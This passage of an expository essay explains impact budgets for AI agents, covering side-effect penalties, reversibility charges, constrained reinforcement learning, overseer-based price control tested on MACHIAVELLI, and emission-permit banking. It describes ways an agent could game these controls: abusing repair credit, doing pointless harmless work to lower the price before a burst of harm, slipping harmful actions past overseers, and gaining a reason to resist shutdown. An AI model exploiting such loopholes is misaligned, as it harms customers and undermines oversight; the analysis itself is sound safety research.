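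The usual remedy is to simulate two futures, one in which the agent takes the action and then does nothing more, and one in which it does nothing from the start. With this addition, AUP achieved the best possible outcome in all five of Turner and colleagues' test gridworlds. The same method failed in two gridworlds when its baseline was the starting state, and in one when its baseline was the world without the agent, because it made a rescue and then undid it. The successful agents had perfect models of their gridworlds, but no company has a perfect model of its servers and customers.

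Simulating inaction can also make an action use too much or too little of the budget. Lindner and colleagues point out that an agent can't get credit for planning its landing if the simulation stops it in mid-jump. Similarly, when the server agent pauses a database to move it, the simulation leaves the database paused, so the pause uses as much of the budget as a permanent outage. Krakovna and colleagues note the opposite error in their 2018 paper: if a car would crash when the agent did nothing, the agent could spill coffee in it without using any of the budget.

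### Why the steps may not sum to the plan

The total charge for a plan can be wrong even if the charge for each step is defensible. Krakovna and colleagues show this with an agent that has to open the front door of a house to go to the shop. If the door stays open, the wind will knock over a vase. Suppose the vase is worth 20 units.

When the agent opens the door, the simulation predicts a broken vase, so the account deducts 20 units. Once the door is open, the vase will break if the agent does nothing, so walking away uses no more units. An agent that closes the door has harmed nothing but has still used 20 units. Under a measure that also counts gains, such as AUP, closing the door would use another 20, so the harmless plan would use 40 units, twice as many as the harmful one. The same problem arises when the server agent opens a firewall port to transfer files and should close it afterwards.

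Krakovna and colleagues therefore recommend comparing the agent's state with what would have happened had it done nothing since the start of the task. Closing the door then lowers the impact. But this baseline again gives the agent a reason to return the vase to the belt, so they suggest rewarding the agent in every state where the task remains done. Lindner and colleagues object that a reward large enough to stop the agent from undoing the task may also make it ignore side effects of the finished work. They add that many tasks have no clear moment of completion, and that an agent that keeps receiving reward after it finishes has a reason to resist shutdown. In their view, nobody has yet found a baseline that encourages closing the door and discourages breaking the vase.

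Naiff and Goel describe a measure that charges each step for the change in the agent's distance from the baseline, so the charges always add up to the final distance, apart from discounting. If a plan takes the distance from 0 to 3, then to 8, then back to 2, the charges are 3, 5 and −6, which sum to 2. But an agent can also take the shop offline for a day, bring it back and end with a total of zero. The negative charges are a form of credit for repair, which an agent could abuse in other ways.

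A better compromise for an account may be to measure impact over whole jobs. Naiff and Goel consider resetting the baseline whenever the agent commits to a new plan, so that it has a reason to close doors it opened during the plan but not to reverse work from long ago, which other people may now depend on. The company could estimate the impact of the complete file move, including any disruption along the way, and deduct it before the agent starts. This would still miss harm that appears only after the job ends.

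### Charging for what remains after recovery

Much of the difficulty comes from predicting how the world would have developed without an action. Charges based on reversibility ask a narrower question, which is how much of the damage someone could repair. The four classes of action in *Revisable by Design* suggest a starting point:

| Class | Example | Charge |
|---|---|---|
| No effect | Reading a log | nothing |
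| Undoable | Moving a file to another folder | the cost of moving it back |
| Compensable | Sending customers a mistaken message | the cost of a correction, plus any annoyance that remains |
| Final | Deleting the only copy of a file | the full loss |

Better planning can't reduce how much these actions use up once the agent has taken them, so the company has to change the tools, for example by making the delete command move files to a recycle bin. *Revisable by Design* also rates a task by the share of its tools that are harmless or exactly undoable, and uses that share to derive a minimum number of actions that are neither. This minimum holds only if the agent uses its tools about equally often. For example, a server agent may spend 99% of its time reading logs even though one of its four tools is dangerous.

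Classifying actions by reversibility is too coarse to determine how much of the budget each should use, because irreversible actions differ enormously in severity. Krakovna and colleagues' 2020 paper compares breaking an egg with setting the kitchen on fire. If a task requires an irreversible step, a safeguard based only on reversibility stops discouraging further irreversible effects. In the paper's coin-collecting puzzles, where picking up a coin was itself irreversible, agents with this safeguard pushed boxes against walls as often as agents with none.

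Mohammadi and Bindschaedler instead charge the loss that remains after all available recovery. The future loss is uncertain, so they use a cautious estimate, usually the 95th percentile, which the actual loss will exceed only 5% of the time. In their simulation of purchasing agents, the company recovers 75% of an order's value on average, but less than half in bad cases. A $10,000 order therefore has an expected loss of $2,500 but a charge of $5,200. Because the charges are this cautious, a fully used account corresponds to only about half the tolerated loss. Even so, in a simulated mix of refundable and final transactions, correct charges of this kind let through 1.8 times as much value as a cap on the face value of the orders. The advantage fell to 1.2 times as the types of transaction became more alike.

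The design takes the charges from a registry the operator maintains, because an agent could describe a nonrefundable payment as refundable. When the design can't match an action to a class in the registry, it applies the highest charge among the classes the action might belong to.

Percentile-based charges can miss rare, large losses that add up over many actions. Suppose a clean-up command has a 4% chance of destroying data worth 100 units and otherwise does no harm. Its 95th-percentile loss is zero, so an agent could run it a thousand times without using any budget, even though the expected total loss would be 4,000 units. Mohammadi and Bindschaedler acknowledge that percentiles can understate combined risk and point to expected shortfall, the average loss in the worst 5% of cases, as an alternative. The command destroys the data in four-fifths of those cases, so each run would use 80 units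 of the budget.

An action's charge can also include the effort of undoing it. Canonaco, Pozanco and Borrajo (2026), in *Cost-Sensitive Reversibility of Non-Deterministic Actions*, calculate the cost of returning to the exact state before an action, in the best and worst cases. In their example of an agent shopping online, returning a delivered item costs 10 and every other action costs 1. Adding an item to the cart costs at most 1 to undo. If the agent places an order and the item ships, getting back to a full cart costs at least 12, because the agent has to return the item, search for it again and add it again. The worst case has no upper limit, since the item may be out of stock any number of times. Canonaco and colleagues suggest that an agent should ask a person before taking an action whose worst-case cost of undoing is too high or unknown.

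They tested 1,871 actions from standard planning problems. With good luck, 900 could be undone, but they could limit the number of actions this would take in the worst case for only 383. The median limit was one action. Another 506 of the 900 can always be undone eventually, but doing so may take any number of attempts. They proved 158 actions irreversible and could not determine whether the remaining 813 were reversible. The method searches only a limited set of ways to undo an action, so ways that take fewer actions may exist. If a company's tools behaved similarly, a rule that required a worst-case limit would send most actions to a person.

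The effort needed to undo an action is also a poor measure of the harm it does before someone reverses it. Restoring a colleague's access takes one command, whether the agent locked them out for a minute or for all of payday. The charge for a lockout would have to account for the expected delay before someone notices.

### One unit or several

Climate policy has long had to put different kinds of harm on one scale. Governments usually convert methane, nitrous oxide and other warming gases to CO2 equivalents by comparing the heat a tonne of each gas traps over a chosen period with the heat trapped by a tonne of carbon dioxide. Over 100 years, a tonne of methane from fossil fuels counts as about 30 tonnes of carbon dioxide. Over 20 years it counts as more than 80, because methane traps most of its heat early, before it breaks down. Choosing between the two periods is a value judgment about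 how much the near future matters.

A single total in CO2 equivalents doesn't show how warming changes over time. If a country emits the same amount of methane every year, the amount in the air eventually levels off, and so does most of the warming, whereas steady carbon dioxide emissions keep adding warming. Two countries with equal totals can therefore have quite different effects on the temperature in 2100.

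A common unit for agents would depend on the period in the same way. Suppose an outage brings 40 complaints in the first week and none afterwards, while a leaked customer list brings 10 a week for a year. The leak is a quarter as bad as the outage when judged over one week, but 13 times as bad when judged over a year. A company that renews its budget every month might count only that month's complaints, and leaks would then use up far too little of the budget.

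Measuring impact in the wrong unit can even lead an agent to choose the more harmful action. Lindner and colleagues describe an AI system that runs a chemical plant and is penalised for each kilogram of waste. It chooses the reaction that produces the least waste, even though that waste may be the most toxic. A larger penalty doesn't make the agent distinguish poison from oxygen, and a large enough one makes it shut the plant down.

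The alternative is to keep several budgets and allow an action only if every budget has enough left for what the action would use up. *Cost-Utility Alignment in LLM Agent Trajectories* (2026) tracks computing resources, money and risk separately, but groups all harms together under risk. Mohammadi and Bindschaedler allow money, data loss, availability and legal exposure to be counted separately, but their simulations count only money.

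Separate budgets for each kind of harm prevent an agent from causing more of one kind because it caused less of another. If leaking a customer record uses 2 units and everything counts against one budget of 100, an agent that causes no outages could leak 50 records. If the budget is split into 90 units for outages and 10 for privacy, it could leak only 5. The split would also block a useful job that needs 12 privacy units, even if the agents had used none of the outage budget that month.

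A shared unit makes sense where the company would accept trading one kind of harm for another. It can convert an hour's outage into lost sales fairly easily, so money and availability can share a budget. Privacy is a poor candidate, because the people whose records leak gain nothing from the company's better uptime, and the law may forbid the trade. Lost data falls in between. The company can put a price on files it could recreate, but it may want a separate limit for files it could never replace.

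## How one agent plans with what is left

Suppose the company has set its charges, and one server agent has the whole 100 units for the month. Before each action, the agent has to compare what the units would achieve now with what they could achieve later, without knowing what will happen in the rest of the month. A standard model for this problem in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which programs learn from rewards, is the constrained Markov decision process.

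An ordinary Markov decision process consists of states, actions, a reward for each action, and the probabilities that an action leads from one state to another. These probabilities depend only on the current state and action, and not on how the agent got there. The constrained version adds a charge for each action, which researchers in this field call a cost, and a limit *d*. The agent then looks for a policy, a rule for choosing actions, that solves

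maximise expected total reward, subject to expected total charge ≤ *d*

### On average or in every run

Because this limit applies to the expected charge, a plan can satisfy it and still overdraw the budget. Suppose the agent can move the company's files by a method that uses nothing half the time and 200 units the other half. The expected charge is 100 units, which satisfies a limit of 100, but the plan overdraws the budget by 100 units in half of the months on average.

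The same thing can happen when nothing during the task is random. In *Sauté RL*, Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues (2022) trained simulated agents to balance a double pendulum with a budget of 40 units. Under two standard methods, the agents learned to favour the task when they started in some positions and to save units when they started in others. Their average use stayed within the budget, but individual runs varied widely, and a few resembled those of an agent with no limit. A server agent trained this way might exceed its budget in busy months and offset this by using less in quiet ones.

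The alternative is to require that the total stay within *d* with probability one, which can be too strict. If each restart had a one-in-a-million chance of destroying a database worth 150 units, the agent could never restart anything. Sootla and colleagues accept that such a limit doesn't suit every application. They also tried limiting the average total in the worst runs, the expected shortfall that Mohammadi and Bindschaedler suggest for single charges. This worked fairly well for two simulated vehicles but failed for a robot arm.

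### Letting the agent see the balance

To stay within a limit in every run, an agent generally has to know how much it has already used. *Effects of Safety State Augmentation on Safe Exploration* (Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a robot whose two safe routes through a hazardous area cross in the middle. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the limit is 10 units. The first route uses 7 units before the crossing and 2 after it, and the second uses 2 before and 7 after. Either route uses 9 units in total, but a robot that starts on the first and switches to the second at the crossing uses 14. If the robot observes only its position, it can't tell at the crossing whether it has 3 units left or 8.

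Sauté RL solves this by making the remaining budget *z* part of the state. It starts at *d*, and after each action it becomes

*z*′ = (*z* − charge)/γ

where γ is a discount factor of at most 1. Whenever *z* is below zero, the agent receives an infinite penalty in place of its usual reward. A policy with any chance of overdrawing then has an infinitely bad expected result, so if a policy with a finite result exists, the best one never overdraws.

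The table follows a budget of 100 through four actions, with and without discounting.

| Action | Charge | Left if γ = 1 | Left if γ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of the month | – | 100 | 100 |
| Restart several services | 20 | 80 | 88.9 |
| Read logs | 0 | 80 | 98.8 |
| Move a shared folder | 30 | 50 | 76.4 |
| Close some old accounts | 10 | 40 | 73.8 |

With γ = 0.9, the agent's remaining budget rises by almost 10 units after it reads the logs. Unused budget grows at every step, which has the same effect as counting later harm for less. The 30 units for the shared folder, two steps after the first action, use up only 30 × 0.9² = 24.3 of the original 100. If the agent did nothing for 22 steps, its 100 units would grow to more than 1,000, and it could then cause ten times the intended harm without exceeding the limit. Even with γ = 0.99, the budget doubles in 69 steps.

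Discounting later charges keeps the total finite when a task has no end, but locking a customer out in the fourth week does as much harm as locking one out in the first. Sootla and colleagues set the discount factor γ to 1 for the charges in all their Sauté RL experiments, which means they did not discount them. A company should do the same unless it has chosen a rule that makes saved allowance grow.

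The experiments mostly support the theory. Sootla and colleagues added the remaining budget to the inputs of three learning algorithms. When the task was to swing a pendulum upright with a budget of 30, all three stayed within the limit in every test run, while the standard methods did not. In a harder simulation, where a robot had to reach a goal without entering hazardous areas, a few runs still exceeded the budget, and in a few others the agent did worse at the task because it was protecting its budget.

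A trained agent can fall short of the theory partly because the penalty has to be finite in practice. Raising it from 0 to 100 per step reduced the number of runs that exceeded the double pendulum's budget, but raising it to 10,000 or more increased that number again, probably because such large penalties disrupt learning. Sauté RL also does not prevent the agent from exceeding its budget during training.

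When Sootla and colleagues kept the penalty but hid the remaining budget, the agent in the double pendulum task left much of its allowance unused and did worse at the task. Agents that could see the remaining budget could also handle different limits, but a policy trained only with a budget of 60 exceeded its limit in some runs when given 40 or 80. Training with random budgets between 5 and 100 produced a policy that stayed within the limit more reliably. A server agent trained this way might cope if the company cut the month's total halfway through, because it would see a smaller balance.

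### Avoiding dead ends

An agent can have plenty of budget left and still be unable to finish what it started. Suppose the server agent has 30 units left and is deciding how to move a set of shared folders.

| First action | Charge now | Least further charge | Total | Fits within 30? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Move everything at once | 20 | 15, to repair broken links | 35 | no |
| Move the first folder and check it | 2 | 12 | 14 | yes |
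| Leave the folders where they are | 0 | 0 | 0 | yes |

If the agent looked only at the next charge, it could move everything at once and end up with 10 units and 15 units' worth of repairs.

*Beyond Hard Constraints* (Brahmanage and Kumar, 2026) proposes a method called budget-conditioned reachability to rule out such actions. For each state *s*, it estimates *V*(*s*), the lowest expected total charge from then on, and *Q*(*s*, *a*), the lowest expected total if the agent starts with action *a*. An agent with δ units left may take only actions for which *Q*(*s*, *a*) ≤ δ. At least one such action exists if *V*(*s*) ≤ δ. Neither quantity depends on the reward, so the designer can estimate both first and then train the agent to choose the most rewarding of the permitted actions.

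If the outcome of every action is certain, subtracting each charge from δ and checking *Q* at every step guarantees that the agent stays within its limit. If outcomes are uncertain, the agent can pass the check and later be unable to finish within the limit. Suppose it has 10 units left and can start converting an old archive. Starting has no charge. Finishing takes 4 units if the archive is in good order and 16 if it is a mess, and the two are equally likely. *Q* is 10, so the agent may start. If the archive turns out to be a mess, the agent still has 10 units, but it can't finish with them.

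Brahmanage and Kumar therefore replace the exact balance with

δ′ = *V*(*s*′) + (δ − *Q*(*s*, *a*))/γ

where *s*′ is the state the agent ends up in. In the example, with γ = 1, the agent's budget drops to 4 if the archive is in good order and rises to 16 if it is a mess. It is still 10 on average. The same holds in general, because *Q*(*s*, *a*) is the charge now plus γ times the expected *V*(*s*′):

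charge + γ × expected δ′ = charge + γ × expected *V*(*s*′) + δ − *Q*(*s*, *a*) = δ

The agent therefore always has a permitted action, and its expected total stays within the limit. But an agent with an unlucky archive uses 16 units when it had only 10, because the guarantee covers the average, as in the original constrained problem. To stay within 10 units every time, the agent would have to plan for the worst case and leave the archive alone. A company that used this method would also need to track the number of units left separately, since δ no longer equals that number.

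The method can learn from existing records, so an agent need not experiment on working systems. Brahmanage and Kumar tested it on 38 simulated robot and driving tasks. Average charges were within the limit in all 38, and in 16 the method outperformed every method they compared it with. Here too, individual results can differ widely from the average. In a task where a robot has to press buttons, the mean charge was 0.79 times the limit but the standard deviation was 2.10 times the limit, so some results must have been far above it.

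They also trained an agent to steer a ship through the Singapore Strait, using about two years of recorded traffic. In simulations of the most crowded situations, the agent came within 555 metres of another ship in 26% of runs, compared with 30% for the human captains in the records, and it reached its destination in 88% of runs. Three other methods had fewer close encounters but reached the destination in only 73%, 23% and 0% of runs. The other ships replayed their recorded courses, so they couldn't react to the agent.

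### Starting with a smaller budget

Without such records, an agent that learns by trial and error has to cause some harm before it learns what to avoid. In their paper on safe exploration, Sootla and colleagues limit this harm by starting training with a small budget and raising it in stages, for example from 10 to 25 in steps of 5. They noticed that agents with smaller budgets usually caused smaller bursts of harm early in training.

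A fixed schedule can't respond when an agent does badly, so two automatic schedules were also tested. One adjusts the budget according to the gap between planned and actual charges, including gaps from earlier rounds. The other learns by trial and error when to raise or lower the budget by a level. In the pendulum task, both reduced the number of training runs that exceeded the budget. In harder robot tasks, a fixed schedule generally lowered the charges during training and left rewards about the same. Learning was slower, because the agent in effect learns a series of policies, one for each budget.

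No schedule removed the first burst of violations, and Sootla and colleagues see no way to prevent it without assuming more about the environment. This is a good reason to train a new server agent on a copy of the servers. TurnTrout similarly advises starting with a tiny allowance, but as a way to find out how large the allowance should be, which the designer already knows in this case.

### Tasks without an end

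Server maintenance never ends, so the company may prefer to limit the average charge per step. Yu, Bae and Lee (2026) point out in *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation* that a limit on the discounted total doesn't achieve this. For example, an agent might do no harm for 500 steps and then cause 1 unit of harm at every step forever. With γ = 0.99, the discounted total is about 0.66 units, but the long-run average is 1 unit per step.

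Yu and colleagues track a running excess, the charges so far minus what the limit would have allowed by then, and add it to the state. A penalty function turns the excess into a score, which is zero while the excess is zero or negative and then rises, slowly at first and linearly after that. At each step the agent loses reward equal to any rise in the score, or gains reward equal to any fall. If the score goes from 0 to 4, then to 9, then back to 1, the adjustments are −4, −5 and +8, which add up to −1. The total depends only on the final score, so the agent gains nothing by running up an excess and working it off again. Because the score rises linearly when the excess is large, the adjustment for any one step doesn't grow without limit during a long task.

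They prove that, with high probability, both the total excess after *T* steps and the reward lost compared with the best policy grow roughly in proportion to √*T*. A task that lasts 100 times as long may then have about 10 times the total excess, or a tenth as much per step. In ten simulation runs of 32,000 steps each, both quantities grew more slowly than the number of steps, whereas the excess of two older algorithms grew in proportion to it.

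The proof assumes that the agent knows the charges in advance and that the world is small enough for the algorithm to list every state. Although the average excess shrinks towards zero, the total excess can keep growing. That may be acceptable when the side effect is slow pages, but not when it is the loss of files that have no other copy.

### Adjusting a price instead

Setting the right price per unit of impact can also keep an agent near a limit, without the agent having to plan around a balance. In the running example, an extra unit is worth 10 − 0.1*x* to task A, so at a price of 4 the agents working on it would stop at 60 units. A company that wanted to limit task A to 60 units but didn't know the formula could start with any price, raise it when the agents used more than 60 and lower it when they used less. The price would settle at 4, the extra task value that one more unit would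 bring, which is called the shadow price of the budget. Many training methods for constrained decision processes work like this, including one of the two that overdrew in single runs of the double pendulum task.

Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, adjust the price while a trained agent is at work. Their method, Calibrated Collective Oversight, repeats four steps:

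1. The agent gives each available action a utility *U*. One of the actions is a safe baseline, such as doing nothing.
2. Several overseers, which can be smaller AI models, also score the actions. The penalty Δ for an action is the sum of the differences between its scores and those of the baseline, much as AUP adds up changes in what an agent could achieve.
3. The agent takes the action with the highest *U* − λΔ, where λ is the price.
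4. Someone or something measures the resulting loss on a scale from 0 to 1, and λ rises by η(loss − α), where α is the target for the average loss and η sets how fast the price changes.

If α and η are both 0.1, a loss of 1 raises the price by 0.09 and a harmless step lowers it by 0.01. Nine harmless steps therefore offset the rise from one such loss, so the price stays level overall when one step in ten causes a loss of 1.

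Adding up all the changes in λ over *T* steps shows why this controls the average:

λ at the end − λ at the start = η × (total loss − α*T*)

Dividing by η*T* and rearranging gives

average loss = α + (λ at the end − λ at the start)/(η*T*)

The last term shrinks towards zero as *T* grows, provided λ stays within fixed bounds. λ has an upper bound because a high enough λ makes the penalty outweigh any gain in utility. The agent then takes the baseline action, which causes no loss, and λ falls again. The average loss therefore can't stay above α in the long run, however the agent's circumstances change. If the agent's preferred actions are harmless, λ keeps falling and the average stays below α.

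This argument assumes that the baseline action is harmless and that the overseers score every other action at least slightly differently from it. If they gave a harmful action exactly the same scores as the baseline, the agent could take it no matter how heavily impact was penalized.

The average can also take a long time to come down. Overman and Bayati construct a case in which the agent prefers a harmful action until the price rises far enough. If that action yields 9 more units of utility than the baseline, its penalty is 1, and the price starts at zero, the agent causes 100 full losses in a row with the figures above. Their bound guarantees an average within one percentage point of the target only after 9,100 steps.

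They tested the method on MACHIAVELLI, a benchmark of text adventure games in which players can often get ahead by lying, stealing or hurting people. Claude Sonnet 4.5 played, and five copies of the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 served as overseers, each assigned one ethical question such as honesty or harm. Separate calls to Sonnet counted the violations, and the loss was the number of violations beyond those in the least bad available option. The table gives averages over ten games of 100 steps each, and rewards are comparable only within a game.

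| Setting | *Hero of Kendrickstone*: violations | Reward | *Pendragon Rising*: violations | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always the baseline action | 0% | 35.0 | 0% | 250.0 |
| Target of 5% | 6.2% | 39.5 | 6.1% | 316.2 |
| Target of 10% | 10.9% | 49.0 | 8.2% | 332.2 |
| Target of 15% | 12.7% | 55.5 | 12.0% | 343.3 |
| No price | 21.5% | 54.0 | 30.0% | 435.0 |

Violations came close to the targets in both games but were a little too high at the 5% target. Overman and Bayati suggest that 100 steps were too few for the early losses to average out. In *Hero of Kendrickstone*, the 15% target cut violations by about two-fifths with no loss of reward, while in *Pendragon Rising* the agent lost about a fifth of its reward even at that target.

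In these games the controller learned of each violation immediately, but a company often wouldn't. Overman and Bayati show that if losses are discovered at most *D* steps late, the bound on the total loss rises by *D*. For a deleted invoice, *D* could be thousands of steps. Random errors in measuring losses average out over time, but consistently overlooking one kind of harm leaves the average wrong.

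Overman and Bayati also say the method is poorly suited to very rare catastrophes. No loss can count for more than 1, so erasing the customer database would raise the price no more than any other full loss, and the price would rise only after the data was gone.

Less extreme harm can also come all at once, because good behaviour early on allows bad behaviour later. With α and η at 0.1, suppose the server agent spends 900 steps reading logs and doing other harmless work. The price falls by 9. If harmful actions then become useful, the agent can cause 100 full losses in a row before the price returns to its starting level. The average over the 1,000 steps is exactly the promised 10%, but the customers get all the disruption at once. An agent that planned ahead could even lower the price by reading logs it didn't need. The running excess that Yu and colleagues use has a similar weakness, since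 it can fall far below zero and the agent incurs no penalty until it has used up the surplus.

Overman and Bayati don't let λ fall below zero in one version of their method. If λ starts at zero, the 900 harmless steps leave it there and give the agent no extra allowance, and the summation above now limits the losses over any stretch of work, however well the agent behaved before it. If a λ of 0.9 is always enough to make the agent choose the baseline, the total loss over any 100 steps is at most 20, made up of the 10 that the target allows and 10 more while λ rises.

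## Saving unused allowance and borrowing from later periods

The server company renews its budget every month, so it must decide what happens when its agents finish a month with units left over, or run out while valuable work remains. It can let unused units expire or allow banking, which means keeping them for a later period. It can also allow borrowing, which means using a later period's allowance now. Economists have studied banking and borrowing closely since the 1990s, when the United States began to let power stations save their permits to emit sulphur dioxide.

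### How saving connects one month's price to the next

A firm with a spare permit can sell it today and invest the money, or keep it and sell it next year. It will keep the permit if it expects the price to rise faster than the interest rate, and sell it if it expects a slower rise. As firms do this, today's price moves until the expected rise equals the interest rate. Cronshaw and Brown-Kruse (1996), in *Regulated Firms in Pollution Permit Markets with Banking*, show that firms are willing to bank permits when the price rises at the interest rate, but not when it rises more slowly. Such a market meets its emission targets at the lowest total cost, but may not do so if the government also regulates the firms' profits. Rubin (1996), in *A Model of Intertemporal Emission Trading, Banking, and Borrowing*, likewise finds that competing firms emit on the same schedule that a planner would choose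 to minimise total cost. Both models assume that everyone knows the future.

For a company with agents, the counterpart of the interest rate is how much more it values a gain now than the same gain later. Suppose it gives its agents 50 units in each of two months, and an extra unit is worth 10 − 0.1*x* in each, where *x* is the impact used that month. Suppose also that a gain this month is worth 25% more to the company than the same gain next month. That is a very high rate, which makes the effect easy to see. If the agents can move units freely between the months, they should do so until an extra unit is worth 1.25 times as much next month as it is now:

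10 − 0.1*x*₂ = 1.25 × (10 − 0.1*x*₁), where *x*₁ + *x*₂ = 100

| | Use in month 1 | Price in month 1 | Use in month 2 | Price in month 2 | Total value today |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No transfers | 50 | 5 | 50 | 5 | 675.0 |
| Free transfers | 55.6 | 4.44 | 44.4 | 5.56 | 677.8 |

The prices are each month's shadow prices. Free transfers raise the total value by only 0.4%, because the two months offer the same work and impatience is the only reason to move allowance between them.

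Transfers help more when the months differ. Suppose only task B is available in the first month and only task A in the second. If the agents have already used *x* units in a month, an extra unit is worth 6 − 0.1*x* in the first month and 10 − 0.1*x* in the second. They should save 20 of the first month's 50 units, using 30 units in the first month and 70 in the second. The total value is 590, compared with 550 without the transfer.

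Many programmes allow saving but forbid borrowing. In the first example, the agents would like to borrow 5.6 units but can't, so they use 50 each month and the price stays at 5. Schennach (1998), in *The Economics of Pollution Permit Banking in the Context of Title IV*, derives the general pattern. The price rises at the interest rate while firms hold saved permits, and more slowly once those are gone, because firms can't borrow the later permits they would like to use early. The price can't make an upward jump that everyone expects, because firms would save permits beforehand until the jump disappeared.

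### Exchange rates between months

The agents that borrow 5.6 units also bring 5.6 units of harm forward. Kling and Rubin (1997), in *Bankable permits for the control of environmental pollution*, object to free borrowing because firms that count only their own costs and ignore the harm to others will often pollute too much early on and too little later.

Suppose, in the example, that each unit does harm worth 5 in the month when it occurs, and the company discounts harm at the same rate as task value. The best plan is then 50 units a month, because the 50th unit is worth as much as the harm it does. With free transfers, the agents continue in the first month until an extra unit brings only 4.44, less than the harm of 5. The transfer seemed to gain 2.8, but it loses that amount once the company subtracts the harm.

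The remedy that Leiby and Rubin (2001), in *Intertemporal permit trading for the control of greenhouse gas emissions*, propose is an exchange rate between periods. If agents have to repay 1.25 units next month for every unit they borrow now, the 25% advantage of acting early disappears and they use 50 units in each month. Leiby and Rubin prove that a regulator can achieve the best path over time by setting two things correctly, the total and the exchange rate. For pollution that builds up, their result amounts to letting each saved permit grow at the rate

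(current harm from one more unit of pollution already present ÷ discounted value of its future harm) − rate at which the pollution decays

If a unit does the same harm in every period that it lasts, this works out at the discount rate. If most of the harm comes later, the first term is small and the rate falls to zero or below. The right exchange rate therefore depends on the side effect:

- **An interruption to the web shop.** Customers suffer at once, so a unit borrowed from next month should cost 1.25 units to repay.
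- **A deleted invoice that nobody needs until the end of the tax year.** The loss is the same whether the agent deletes it in October or in November, so the exchange should be one for one.
- **A mistaken message to customers who decide in December whether to renew.** If customers forget a tenth of their annoyance each month, an October mistake has faded to 0.81 of its original size by December, and a November mistake to 0.9. A unit saved in October should therefore buy only 0.9 units in November.

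Fell, MacKenzie and Pizer (2012) note in *Prices versus quantities versus bankable quantities* that emission trading programmes have in practice exchanged permits one for one between periods. A company that wanted a different rate for agents would need to know how each kind of harm develops over time, which nobody has measured for agents.

An exchange rate meant to discourage borrowing can make savings grow dangerously if it applies to them too. At 25% a month, 50 saved units would become 466 after ten months. The same problem arose in Sauté RL, where discounting the charges made an unused budget grow. A cautious operator could require 1.25 units in repayment for each unit borrowed but carry savings forward one for one.

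### Saving for surprises

So far the company has known the future, but the need for impact often comes as a surprise, for example when a fault forces the agents to restart many services. Savings let them spread the extra demand over several months. Fell and colleagues give a simple formula for a case with no discounting, where surprises in different periods are unrelated. If the savings will last for *s* more periods after this one, then

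change in price = size of the surprise ÷ (1 + *s*)

Suppose a company allows its agents 50 units a month. When they use *x* units in a month, an extra unit is normally worth 10 − 0.1*x*, so the price is 5. A fault then makes every extra unit worth 6 more for one month. With no savings, the agents still use 50 units, and the price jumps to 11. If they have 50 units saved and can spread the adjustment over six months, the price rises only to 6. They use 100 units during the fault, then 40 in each of the next five months, which restores the savings.

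Spreading use across months works only if the surprise is temporary. If the fault will make units just as valuable in every later month, the agents have no reason to use more now and less later. They also need savings to draw on, so Fell and colleagues conclude that firms absorb surprises most easily when they are already saving for another reason, such as a cap that will soon tighten.

Their numerical model of American climate policy suggests that a cap with banking would work much like a fixed price for about two decades. Over that time, it would capture more than 80% of a price's advantage over fixed annual caps, a gain of about $1 billion a year. As the saved allowances run down, the system would gradually go back to working like an ordinary cap.

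This is an advantage only where a price would have been better than a cap. In Weitzman's comparison of the two, a cap is better when the harm from each extra unit rises steeply. With banking, the agents in the example caused 100 units of impact in a single month. If each unit always does harm worth 5, moving the saved units to the month of the fault leaves the company 150 better off. If the harm from an extra unit is 5 at the 50th unit and rises by 0.3 with each further unit, the company ends up 300 worse off, because its staff face twice the usual disruption at once. A company that set a monthly limit to protect its staff from busy months should therefore be reluctant to let agents carry over much unused allowance.

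### What American power stations did with their savings

The US Acid Rain Program tested banking on a large scale. From 1995 to 1999, it capped sulphur dioxide emissions from the dirtiest power stations. In 2000, it tightened the cap and extended it to many more stations. Each allowance permitted one ton of emissions, and firms could bank unused allowances for later years but could not borrow from future ones.

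Ellerman and Montero, in *The Temporal Efficiency of SO2 Emissions Trading*, report that firms received 38.1 million allowances in the first phase and used 26.4 million. They saved the other 11.65 million, so they cut emissions by about twice as much as the law required. In 2000 and 2001 they used 2.8 million of the saved allowances to emit above the new cap.

Many observers, including Ellerman and Montero, had thought that firms saved too much. Ellerman and Montero then calculated the cheapest schedule of saving across the two phases. Actual savings up to 1999 closely matched a schedule with a real interest rate of 4% and emissions that would have grown by 0.65% a year without the programme, both reasonable figures for the time. If the right interest rate was nearer 3%, firms had saved slightly too little. The rate at which they drew on their savings in 2000 and 2001 also fitted plausible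 assumptions, although those two years covered only the beginning of the drawdown.

Observers mistakenly thought the savings were excessive, partly because they used the higher rate of return that electricity companies usually expect on risky investments. A risk-free rate was appropriate, because allowance prices moved independently of the stock market and investors could therefore avoid the risk of holding allowances by spreading their money. Many firms could also still adjust to the fall in allowance prices by buying different coal, though observers had assumed they were stuck with the expensive equipment they had already installed.

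In a simulation, Ellerman and Montero varied their estimate of the emissions that power stations would have had without the programme by up to 20% in either direction. The first-year allowance price ranged from $54 to $162, but firms saved about 2.1 million allowances in every case. The amount saved depends on how much scarcer allowances will become, and raising or lowering emissions in both phases barely changes that.

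If the server company announces in October that the monthly budget will fall from 100 units to 60 in January, agents that save during the autumn may be planning well, so a growing balance doesn't prove that the budget was too large. But agents may not know their future allocations years ahead, as the power stations did, or have their side effects measured as reliably. Schennach notes that every generating unit had equipment that continuously measured its emissions. Agents have little to plan around if their operator revises the budget each month. Nobody has tested whether agents with an allowance for side effects would save as sensibly as the power companies did.

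### How Europe dealt with too many savings

Saved allowances became a problem in the European Union's carbon market because allowances were more plentiful than planned. The European Commission's *Publication of the total number of allowances in circulation in 2025* (2026) counts 1.75 billion allowances that firms saved from 2008–2012. *Shooting blanks* (2026), a briefing from Carbon Market Watch, which campaigns for stricter limits, puts the surplus at the start of 2013 at more than two billion, about as much as that year's cap. The EU had fixed the supply years in advance, so supply didn't fall when demand did, and firms could also use credits from projects abroad. The price dropped as low as €5 a tonne, which gave companies little reason to cut emissions.

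The EU responded with the Market Stability Reserve, which began operating in 2019. Each year the Commission counts the allowances in circulation, and that number determines how many it withholds from auctions or adds to them.

| Allowances in circulation | Effect on later auctions |
|---|---|
| More than 1,096 million | An amount equal to 24% of them goes into the reserve |
| 833 to 1,096 million | The excess over 833 million goes into the reserve |
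| 400 to 833 million | No change |
| Fewer than 400 million | The reserve releases 100 million |

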